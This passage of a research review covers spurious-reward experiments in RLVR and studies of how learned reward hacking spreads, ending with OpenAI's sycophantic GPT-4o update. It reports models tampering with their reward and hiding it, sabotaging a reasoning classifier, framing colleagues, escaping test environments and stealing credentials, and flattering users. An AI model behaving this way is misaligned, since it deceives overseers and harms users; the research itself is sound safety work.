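Effect sizes in these experiments are therefore a poor guide to those in a large run, especially since the loss from one faulty verifier varied more than tenfold between implementations of the same experiment. Developers can more easily reuse the methods for testing a verifier in advance. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 answers per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. This count correlated at 0.80 with how much reward such answers received during training. It indicated which problems would reward wrong answers, but not whether the model would learn anything harmful from them.

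## Experiments in which an uninformative reward still improves scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on rewards that carried little or no information about the task, including a coin toss. One model's test score rose nearly as much as it did with correct rewards. A model can't learn mathematics from a coin toss, and it can't exploit one either, because its average reward is one half whatever it writes. A higher score after RLVR may therefore reflect neither new skill nor exploitation of the reward.

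Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters specialised for mathematics. They used GRPO for 300 steps, with 16 sampled answers per question and no KL penalty. Before training, the model scored 49.4 percent on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 problems.

| Reward | Answers that earned a 1 | Gain on MATH-500, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Those that matched the answer key | 29.1 |
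| Majority vote | Those that matched the untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| Deliberately wrong | Those that matched a most common answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Half of all answers, chosen by chance | 21.4 |
| Format only | Those with anything inside the box for the final answer | 13.8 |

The deliberately wrong reward could still reinforce useful behavior. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong labels were close to the right value, so matching them rewarded mostly sound reasoning. The reward also favored answers in a readable format, since only those could match a label. Neither explanation applies to the random reward, which raised scores by 15 to 20 points whether the chance of a reward was 70 percent, 30 percent or one in a thousand, although the speed of improvement varied.

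### How clipping can strengthen old habits

When rewards are random, the expected advantage of every answer in GRPO is zero, so without clipping the expected update is zero too. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average of its group, so it penalises about as much as it rewards. Random rewards therefore don't help just because most of the rewarded answers are right, since most of the penalised answers are then right too.

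Shao and colleagues argue that clipping upsets this balance. GRPO can make several updates from one batch of answers, and during these updates a token's probability drifts from its value when the model wrote the answer. Their clipping threshold was 20 percent. Once a token's probability has risen by more than that, a positive advantage no longer pushes it up, but a negative advantage still pushes it down, so random rewards push it down on average. Once the probability has fallen by more than 20 percent, random rewards push it up on average.

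These limits affect common and rare tokens differently. A token with an old probability of 0.02 is pushed down once its probability passes 0.024. For a token with an old probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the upward push can apply. Over many steps, this should make the model do more of what it already did most often. Shao and colleagues found that the model's average token probability rose when they trained with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it.

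Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 percent of its answers. Nothing ran the code, so the model made up the output. Answers with code were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for the rest. Training with random rewards gradually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6 percent, and the other uninformative rewards raised it to about 90 percent within 15 steps.

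If the accuracy of answers with and without code had stayed the same, using code 95 percent of the time would have raised the overall score to about 59 percent. That increase is a little under half of the gain from random rewards. The estimate is rough because the model may have used code on easier problems before training.

Shao and colleagues also made every answer begin with a sentence announcing a solution in Python, which raised accuracy from 49.4 to 64.4 percent without any training. Rewarding the model only for including the word "python" worked at least as well. When they withheld the reward from any answer that contained Python, the format-only reward stopped helping, but the deliberately wrong reward gave the same gain on MATH-500 as before, so writing code can't be the only habit behind the gains. Another may be avoiding repetition, since a reward for answers without repeated strings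 also raised scores.

With correct rewards, by contrast, the model's use of code rose sharply at first, then declined as the model became more accurate when it answered in ordinary language. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was learning something from the answer key.

### Why other model families did not gain

Clipping strengthens any model's existing habits, but this raises scores only if those habits help the model answer correctly. OLMo2-7B and the Llama models wrote no code, so they had no coding habit to strengthen. OLMo2-7B-SFT, a fine-tuned version of OLMo2-7B, used code in 98 percent of its answers, but those answers were right only 21 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for its answers without code. Random and other uninformative rewards rarely improved these models and sometimes made them worse.

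The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B was also less accurate with code (39.9 percent) than without (61.5 percent). It improved under most of the rewards, but not the random one. About 94 percent of its gain came from problems where it switched from code to ordinary language. Making a model use code can sharply lower its accuracy if it does not use code well. The opening sentence about Python cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8 to 15.2 percent.

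### Memorised test problems

There is strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pretraining data included MATH-500 problems, probably with solutions. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word 54.6 percent of the time, and gave the right answer to 53.6 percent of these incomplete problems. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On a version of LiveMathBench from May 2025, released after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0 and 2 percent.

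Wu and colleagues then repeated the training on problems that could not have been in that data. A program generated 1,000 random arithmetic expressions with 5 steps and 1,000 with 10 steps, and they used 700 of each for training and 300 for testing. The correct reward depended on how close the answer was to the true value, because the model almost never got every decimal place right. Correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance.

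They conclude that random rewards raise MATH-500 scores by helping the model retrieve memorised answers, and they also attribute this effect to clipping. On MATH-500, the tokens of a memorised answer already have high probabilities, so clipping favours them. In a ten-step calculation, a typical token has a probability of about 0.5, and clipping has little effect on it. The two explanations differ on whether clipping strengthens a way of working or the recall of particular answers.

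The arithmetic experiment doesn't settle this, because its problems were of a different kind as well as new. Writing Python may help a model organise its work on a competition problem but do little for a long sum when nothing runs the code. In that case random rewards would fail to improve arithmetic scores even if the model had memorised nothing. Shao and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate when the numbers in common benchmark problems change, which a model that only recalled answers could not do. It stops using code when the same problems are rewritten with a different story.

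Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorisation inside the trained model. They measured perplexity, which is high when the model assigns a text low probability. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with deliberately wrong rewards, the perplexity of MATH-500 answers fell while that of the full text rose. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. The researchers also copied internal activations from the trained Qwen model into the version from before this training. Activations from layers up to 20 restored many of the correct answers, but those from later layers did not. Scaling certain neurons in the middle layers strengthened or weakened the effect.

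These results fit memorisation, but Yan and colleagues assumed memorisation in part of their method. They treated questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, and used them to find the relevant layers. The model could have got some of those questions right because of better habits instead. On LiveMathBench, their clean comparison, accuracy rose slightly, and the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. They attributed this gain to better formatting and abilities the model already had.

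### An explanation that rejects both clipping and contamination

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both accounts. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and random rewards, clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens. Training without clipping often improved the MATH-500 score, and training with it could lower the score. They also calculate that, with their settings, the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

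That comparison of sizes is not decisive, because under random rewards the ordinary part points in a different direction each time and averages out, whereas a small push that always favours common tokens can add up. The runs without clipping are better evidence. Shao and colleagues had also seen such runs succeed, but the results varied widely between random seeds and showed no meaningful gain on average, so they attributed the successes to chance.

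Chen and colleagues cite gains outside the Qwen-Math family as evidence that contamination doesn't explain the effect. A version of Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 went from 65.6 to 76.6 percent on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards without clipping, before training broke down at around step 150. With clipping, it improved by a similar amount. But they note that both the Llama base model and the R1 teacher show signs of contamination on MATH-500, so its gains don't rule out memorisation. A smaller Qwen-Math model that may also have seen the benchmark gained less, which at least shows that contamination alone isn't enough to produce the larger gains.

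They propose that random rewards help models that are already strong. Suppose $n$ of the $G$ answers in a group are right. Compared with correct rewards, random ones cost the right answers an expected

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

in total reward above the group average. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 if 8 are right and 1.75 if 14 are right, so a strong model has less to lose. But in both cases the loss equals everything the right answers would have gained from correct rewards. The formula can explain why training is steadier for strong models, but it doesn't explain why their scores go up.

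Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used random rewards to test how closely different training algorithms follow the true policy gradient, the direction that raises expected reward fastest. This gradient is zero when the reward is random. Performance stayed flat with algorithms that follow the gradient, such as RLOO and REBEL, but changed with GRPO. This suggests that the gains depend on some way GRPO departs from the gradient, possibly clipping.

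The first version of *Spurious Rewards* left the exact mechanism to later work. In the February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues present clipping as the explanation and say that the gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, still considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. According to the review, the studies do agree that almost any reward can look useful on a benchmark older than the model.

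### A low starting score

Part of the apparent gain arises because the model's starting score was measured with a prompt on which it does poorly. Shao and colleagues put a paragraph of meaningless placeholder Latin in front of each problem, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 49.4 to 68.8 percent without any further training. Compared with 68.8 percent, training with random rewards adds about 2 points and training with correct rewards adds about 10.

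Wu and colleagues found a similar problem with the chat template, a set of markers that separates the user's message from the model's reply. These markers were not in the base model's pretraining data, and the model did much worse with them than without them. Much of the apparent learning was the model adapting to the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers with official or standardised results. They argue that training claimed to improve reasoning should at least raise scores more than careful prompting alone does.

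### New abilities or more reliable ones

Even when rewards are correct and problems are new, RLVR could raise scores in two ways. It could teach the model to solve problems it could not solve before, or it could make the model succeed more often on problems it already solved occasionally. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers to a problem is right. If each answer is right with probability $p$, then

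$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a benchmark has two problems. Before training, the model solves one of them 20 percent of the time and the other 2 percent of the time. After training, it solves the first 90 percent of the time and never solves the second. Averaged over both problems, pass@k is:

| Answers per problem, $k$ | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
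| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model is four times as accurate when each model gives a single answer, which is what most users get. When each gives many answers, the untrained model does better because it still sometimes solves the second problem.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) reports this kind of crossover in models trained with RLVR. The trained models did better when few answers were sampled per problem, but their base models caught up or overtook them when many were. These results suggest that RLVR makes existing abilities more reliable and can narrow the range of problems a model is able to solve. Shao and colleagues see their own results as further support, since random rewards contain nothing from which a model could learn a new ability. But their results show only that some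 gains need no new ability, not what a model can learn from correct rewards.

The results on clean arithmetic problems are better evidence on that question, and they support the opposite answer. Wu and colleagues had the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B attempt each problem 16 times and recorded the best score. Training with correct rewards raised the model's ordinary score above this best-of-16 score. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not reach its own best-of-16 score even with correct rewards, so the result may depend on the model. Sixteen attempts are also too few to reliably find an ability that appears once in a thousand answers.

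A model can beat the best of 16 without learning a new kind of reasoning. Suppose a model gets each step of a ten-step calculation right 70 percent of the time. It then gets the whole calculation right in 2.8 percent of attempts, and at least once in 16 attempts 37 percent of the time. If training raises its accuracy per step to 98 percent, it gets the whole calculation right on the first attempt 82 percent of the time. The model could already do each step, but it can now do long calculations that it almost always failed before. Wu and colleagues describe their result in much the same way, as the transfer of accurate single-step arithmetic to longer problems. Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on how the term is defined.

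Pass@k can also overstate what an untrained model can do, because it usually checks only the final answer. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, Llama got a single AIME 2025 problem right through faulty reasoning. Lucky answers like this become more likely with hundreds of attempts per problem.

### Separating a benign shift from memorisation

A model's benchmark score can rise because the model uses a helpful habit more often, which is benign, or because it recalls the benchmark's answers better, which does not help users with new problems. A placebo run, which repeats the training with random rewards, shows how much of a gain depends on what the verifier checks. *Spurious Rewards* recommends such runs as a control in its 2026 conference version. But they cannot separate the benign shift from memorisation, because random rewards could strengthen either.

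Testing a second model family shows whether a training method works beyond one model. Llama gained little from random rewards, but it had neither Qwen's habit of writing code nor Qwen's memory of MATH-500, so either difference could explain the result.

If a gain persists on problems written after the model's training data was collected, the model can't be recalling the answers. A gain that disappears is harder to interpret. On AIME 2024, format-only, wrong and random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by about 10 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, which was written after the model's data was collected, the gains from rewards other than the correct one ranged from −0.4 to 4.5 points. Memorisation would explain the difference, but so would the 2025 problems being harder or less like those in pretraining. Each benchmark has only 30 problems, and Shao and colleagues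 warn against reading much into differences of less than about 2 points.

Changing the numbers in old problems gives a closer comparison, since the style and difficulty stay similar while the memorised answer becomes wrong. Neither method detects a model exploiting a faulty verifier unless the test uses a better verifier. In the experiment with trains by Helff and colleagues, for example, a list of labels would pass the usual check on new trains as it did on the old ones.

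Comparing pass@k before and after training helps to distinguish greater reliability from new abilities, but it does not detect memorisation. If the model gives a memorised answer once in 50 attempts before training, that answer counts towards pass@k just as a rarely used skill would. If training then makes the model give that answer every time, the pass@k curve changes as it would if the skill had become reliable. Pass@k is therefore much easier to interpret on problems the model cannot have seen.

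## Experiments on how learned cheating spreads

The shortcuts that Helff and colleagues found do no harm outside a puzzle about trains. Small exploits matter more if learning them leads a model to cheat in worse ways, deceive people, or sabotage their work. To find out whether it does, researchers train a model on tasks that reward cheating, then test it in situations that were not part of its training.

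### From flattery to reward tampering

In *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a model on a series of environments that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. The first rewarded political sycophancy, in which the model echoed a user's views. In a later environment, the model could alter a checklist to make unfinished tasks look complete. The researchers used the last environment only for testing. It gave the model access to a version of its own code and let it edit the part that computed its reward.

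The model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or 0.14 percent, and hid the tampering in seven of those. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have tampered about 137 times, so chance cannot explain the difference.

Denison and colleagues also tried to remove the behaviour. They added training against a preference model (a reward model that favours helpful, honest and harmless answers), but this did not significantly change the rate of tampering. Training the model not to flatter users reduced tampering substantially, but the model still tampered more often than one that had never been trained on the series.

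The researchers made tampering easier than normal by telling the model that it was in training and giving it a scratchpad where it could plan without oversight. Everitt and colleagues had already explained why an agent that can access its reward function may have an incentive to change it. The 2024 experiment showed that a language model would occasionally do so even though training had never rewarded that act.

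### Imitating small exploits

Supervised fine-tuning offers an easier test, because researchers can write examples of cheating and train a model to imitate them. Mia Taylor and colleagues did this in 2025 with toy conversations in which the assistant games its grading, many of them unrelated to computers. Yudelson and Ivanov report in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that the trained models also cheated at new tasks, including some that were more realistic and some that called for more serious exploits. Some models, but not all, also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to cheating.

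In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to cheat on invented tasks where the exploit caused only minor harm, such as a wrong weather forecast that leaves someone out in the rain. On tasks where cheating required causing serious harm, the model's rate of successful cheating rose from 28 to 78 percent. All the tasks had a similar structure and explained how the reward would be calculated, so the model may partly have learned to look for loopholes in that kind of prompt.

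Broad misbehaviour after narrow training is called emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom suggest that a model moves from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". If they are right, the effect of learning an exploit depends on whether the model treats the exploit as bad behaviour, a judgement it could have picked up from its pretraining text.

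### Documents that only describe cheating

Researchers can use synthetic document finetuning to train a model on a claim they choose. They have a language model produce thousands of news articles, research papers and blog posts that treat the claim as true, then train the target model to predict the text of these documents, as in pretraining. Afterwards they question the model about the claim directly, give it tasks where the claim matters, and argue against the claim to see whether the model's answers change. Researchers also commonly use the technique to build model organisms, which are models given a known flaw for study.

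In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents describing two fictional worlds. In one, Anthropic's model Claude often hacks its rewards, and in the other it never does. The documents discussed reward hacking but contained no examples of it. They then gave the models requests that slightly encouraged cheating, such as writing a favourable review of a phone from its specifications, and counted how often the models cheated.

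| Model | Before | After documents in which Claude hacks | After documents in which Claude never hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of an internal series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

Two smaller models in the series were exceptions. One didn't cheat more after reading that Claude hacks, and the other, which often failed to stay on task, didn't cheat less after reading that Claude doesn't hack.

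Serious exploits remained rare. After a short round of reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of answers, the Haiku model trained on text about Claude reward hacking tried to replace the function that tested its code in 0.09 percent of attempts. The rate was 0.02 percent for a model trained on neither set of texts. More realistic post-training reduced these attempts to about zero and left only small differences in milder behaviour.

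The documents could still affect later learning after their visible effects had faded. Hu and colleagues first trained the models to be helpful, which left very little reward-seeking in any of them, and then put them in a toy environment that encouraged hacking. Models trained on documents that described Claude as hacking ended up with much more reward-seeking than the others. These results are preliminary. The documents were very concentrated, with at least 92 million tokens on one subject, and this training also made the models somewhat less capable.

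### Hacking in a company's own coding environments

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) combined these lines of work in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model knowledge of some exploits, either through synthetic documents that made up 1 percent of the text in a further round of training or through hints in the prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's production runs, choosing ones where they knew cheating was possible. Models trained this way learned to cheat pervasively.

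They used six measures of misalignment. For three, they asked the model about its goals, AI alignment and the everyday topics that Betley and colleagues had used. In the other three, the model could disrupt a system that was about to monitor it, frame a colleague, or accept an offer from outsiders to help copy it out of the company's control. In the version of the framing scenario described in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the model is a trading assistant whose programme will expand if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and it can invent a violation.

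Models that learned to hack became more misaligned on all of these measures. In some answers, the model's private reasoning described harmful goals while its reply sounded harmless. MacDiarmid and colleagues could compare the two because they had never penalised the reasoning during training. Penalising it might have taught the model to hide its motives there as well.

They also tested the model on safety research in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, by asking it to write instructions for a classifier that detects concerning reasoning. The model wrote less effective instructions than it could have, and its reasoning included the goal of making them look reasonable while leaving room for reward hacking. Nothing in the task encouraged sabotage.

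### Why safety training repaired only the chats

MacDiarmid and colleagues next applied ordinary RLHF safety training with chat-like prompts. The model then behaved well in chats, and its reasoning there looked aligned, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. The result was the same whether the safety training came before or after the reinforcement learning on code.

The RLHF reward was computed only from conversations, so a model that behaved well only in conversations earned the same reward as one that behaved well everywhere. Training in one context often changes behaviour in others, but the coding environments had linked cheating to agentic work, and chat prompts rarely activated that link. Adding agentic scenarios to the safety training removed the misalignment, though this result is hard to interpret if the added scenarios resembled the tests.

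In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) reproduced this pattern with supervised training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20 percent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time when asked what to do if bored on a fishing trip, but never when asked the same about a road trip.

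Harmless data hid misalignment caused by insecure code in the same way. A GPT-4o model trained on 90 percent insecure code and 10 percent helpful conversation gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 percent of ordinary questions, but to 25 percent when the prompt asked for the answer as Python text. Training on 10,000 harmless conversations after the insecure code worked better. Only 0.41 percent of answers to the Python-style prompts were then misaligned, although that was still more than for ordinary questions.

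### Inoculation prompting

Another remedy leaves the cheating in place and changes the training prompt instead. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) added instructions asking for the unwanted behaviour, such as a request for code that only has to pass the given tests, and removed them at test time. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) worked on the idea at the same time and named it in a separate paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting*.

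Suppose a model normally writes code that fits only the visible tests in 2 percent of its answers, but does so in 90 percent when told to. If it trains on examples of such code with a neutral prompt, its normal behaviour has to change a great deal to match them. If the prompt includes the instruction, the model already behaves much as the examples do, so it has less to learn, and its rate without the instruction can stay close to 2 percent. Wichers and colleagues found support for this account in four supervised settings. Inoculation reduced the unwanted behaviour without much loss of the intended skills, and prompts that produced more of the behaviour before training generally worked better.

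A second explanation, for reinforcement learning, is that a model repeatedly rewarded for doing what the prompt forbids also learns to disobey. If the prompt allows the exploit, using it doesn't conflict with being a good assistant. In experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues, telling the model that hacking was acceptable greatly reduced the broader misalignment, although the model hacked more during training. The Decoder reports in *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* that strict instructions not to cheat made the model more likely to do both.

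To reduce misalignment, the prompt allowing hacking had to be present during the original training run. MacDiarmid and colleagues took answers from a run with a prompt that discouraged hacking, replaced that prompt with one that allowed it, and fine-tuned a model on the edited data. The model still became misaligned in agentic tasks.

Attempts to reproduce the benefit of inoculation have had mixed results. Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so honest solutions could not pass. Models that learned to cheat without inoculation became more misaligned, while inoculated models cheated but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never cheated. Golechha and colleagues compared six prompts on a smaller model, with one run each, and found no clear benefit. *Steering RL Training* tested whether inoculation stops a model from learning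 to hack at all, and found that it gave modest protection, which varied widely between runs, and reduced performance somewhat.

### Side effects of inoculation

Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation sometimes made a model more willing to comply with harmful requests. Work by Dubiński and colleagues suggests a larger problem, that the inoculation prompt can become a trigger. They trained GPT-4.1 on examples in which it spoke as Adolf Hitler whenever a question had a certain format. Without inoculation, the model gave Hitler's name as its own 31 percent of the time. With an inoculation prompt about adopting unexpected characters, the models from nine of ten training runs almost never did so under normal conditions. When the researchers put the prompt back, the rate was nearly 100 percent. In some runs, even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters triggered the persona.

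Another inoculation prompt for the same data had milder side effects, and only prompts very close to it acted as triggers. The trigger effect also weakened when a model learned from its own answers, as it does in reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 while training it to give obviously false answers to trivia questions. With the inoculation prompt present, 11.6 percent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if it had trained on its own answers, compared with 21.6 percent if it had trained on another model's. Innocent prompts with similar wording had no effect on the version trained on its own answers. Training on its own answers did not help Qwen3-32B, though. Including the model's reasoning in the training data also weakened the trigger effect but did not remove it. None of these tests used reinforcement learning, so they don't show how strong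 the effect is in a production run.

Jose and Stastny tried to inoculate a model in advance so that it would not need the prompt. They wrote about 56,000 synthetic documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults in their environments, trained the model on them, and then ran the usual reinforcement learning. Every test of belief indicated that the model had adopted this view. It spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debate and approved of its own exploits.

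It became more misaligned anyway. Its final scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs without the documents. An exact permutation test gives a p-value of 0.008, the lowest possible here because there are only 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five. More hacking practice is an unlikely explanation, because both sets of models ended up cheating nearly every time, and GRPO stops updating once every answer in a group earns the same reward.

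Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because they had to override a link between hacking and bad character that the model had learned in pretraining. The documents may have strengthened that link by drawing attention to it. In a second experiment, documents linked reward hacking to a preference for judging actions by their consequences, a link the model did not have before. After reinforcement learning, the hacking models reasoned more in that way. The comparison involves one model and one training environment, and the two sets of documents differed in other ways besides whether the link was new. Still, it shows that a model's stated opinion of cheating does not reliably predict what it will learn from cheating.

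### Training on good behaviour also spreads

If a model can generalise from small exploits to bad character, it might also generalise from good behaviour. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They wrote realistic conversations in which it was difficult to be honest, admit uncertainty, accept correction or treat people fairly, and rewarded the model for doing so. They added a small share of these conversations to an otherwise ordinary reinforcement learning mixture. They also trained a comparison model from the same starting point with the same amount of compute, but without these conversations.

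The model with the extra training did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including Taylor and colleagues' test of reward hacking and tests of deception. If the training had no effect, we would expect about half of the benchmarks to improve. But the benchmarks overlap in what they measure, so the 44 improvements are weaker evidence than 44 independent ones would be.

Two further runs tested transfer between subjects. In one, training on good behaviour only in health conversations improved scores on tests of reward hacking and deception outside health. In the other, training without health or science conversations still improved answers to medical questions, which were graded with physician-written rubrics. Skill at the training task is therefore unlikely to explain all the gains.

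The extra training also made the model more resistant to later harmful fine-tuning. When Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned it to give bad medical advice, its medical answers got worse, but its behaviour in other areas declined much less than that of a model that had had no reinforcement learning. This comparison does not show whether the protection came from the good-behaviour data or would have come from any reinforcement learning. The result also does not rule out the kind of hidden, context-dependent misbehaviour that Dubiński and colleagues found, which ordinary benchmarks can miss.

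### How far the results depend on the set-up

The most common objection to MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments is that they told the model how to cheat. One reply is that a real model could learn the same things from its pretraining data, which includes a growing literature on reward hacking. MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried changing how the documents described hacking, and replacing the documents with hints in the prompt. In each case, the model became misaligned once it had learned to hack. But the documents and hints both present cheating as a recognisable category of behaviour, which may help a model connect it to bad character.

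Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, on a varied set of coding environments without this help, leaving the models to find the exploits themselves. Both learned to cheat and also cheated more often in unfamiliar environments, but the researchers found no broader misalignment from the training.

| Study | How the model learned of exploits | Training environments | Misalignment beyond cheating |
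|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Documents or hints | Anthropic's production coding tasks | On all six measures |
| Golechha and colleagues | Documents, hints or both | Contest problems with three exploits | Inconsistent, mostly on two measures |
| Jose and Stastny | Hints, with or without documents | Problems with wrong tests | Clear rise |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | By trial and error | Varied coding tasks | None found |

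Supplied knowledge is only one of the differences between these studies. Supervised training on insecure code could make Yudelson and Ivanov's models misaligned, so the models were not immune. The researchers also tried to provoke misalignment by telling a model during training that hacking was evil, the reverse of inoculation. The model soon went back to hacking, and its scores on the misalignment tests did not change. The researchers' best guess is that the models learned a set of tricks instead of a general disposition, perhaps because the exploits were so varied. They also say that their training may have been too short or too narrow.

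Another objection is that researchers choose environments for their flaws, whereas a developer tries to remove those flaws. MacDiarmid and colleagues partly answered this by making only half of the environments hackable, and the misalignment still appeared. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. They think a real run could plausibly look like this if Anthropic had not put significant effort into preventing reward hacking.

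The result was severe but narrower than in 2025. In simulated security exercises, the model broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key, sometimes after describing a target as real. It would also tamper with its own reward. Before this training, the same model made no unauthorised attacks. When there was no clear grader, or when misbehaviour would not have earned a high score, the trained model appeared aligned, and Qi and colleagues found no sign of self-preservation or sabotage of research. Its written reasoning during the attacks expressed a strong desire for a high score. The pattern looks more like reward-seeking than general ill will.

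Critics can also question the six measures of misalignment. Golechha and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, dropped two of them when they repeated the experiment on open models. One counted a model as misaligned for replying that it had no goals, and the other required decoding a message that most open models could not read. The remaining measures often gave different results. One of their models framed a colleague in 65 percent of trials but gave misaligned responses in only 2.5 to 5.5 percent of trials on the other three measures, so an average would be a poor summary of its behavior.

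A control model helps separate the effect of hacking from flaws in the test. Golechha and colleagues ran the same training with the exploits disabled, and one of these controls also drifted slightly towards misalignment. Jose and Stastny found that their documents had made the model more likely to disrupt its monitor before any reinforcement learning. They therefore repeated their main comparison without that measure, and the difference remained.

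The sabotage in Claude Code best answers the objection that these experiments are artificial, because the model was doing an ordinary programming job with no invented scenario. Qi and colleagues similarly modelled their exercises on incidents at AI companies and in government testing. Standard alignment tests detected little of their model's misbehaviour, because it misbehaved mainly when it could improve its score.

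## Observations from training runs and released products

The best-documented case of a reward damaging a widely used product is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

### How the GPT-4o update went wrong

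OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once. These cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to the model's memory of users and its training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

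Several changes that are harmless individually can together make training favour flattery. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a frank answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. The frank answer earns the higher reward as long as the primary signal has more than 62.5 percent of the weight. If the primary signal starts with all the weight and each change moves 15 points to user ratings, the frank answer still earns more after one change, when the primary signal has 85 percent. After three changes, the primary signal has 55 percent and training favours the flattering answer.

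OpenAI did not publish any runs with individual changes removed, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each change contributed to the sycophancy. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a fuller account a few days later, it attributed the problem to the combined changes and called this an early assessment. It added that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

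Before launch, the GPT-4o update generally did well in offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave a small share of them the new version and compared their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. The company launched the update despite the testers' impressions because users had responded well, and it later called this the wrong decision.

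The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to the reward. If users rate flattery highly, a more flattering model does better in both training and the test. OpenAI had no separate measure of sycophancy comparable to the answer key that let Wen and colleagues detect a similar problem.

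OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it was clear from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then started adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process and committed to letting behavioural problems block a launch.

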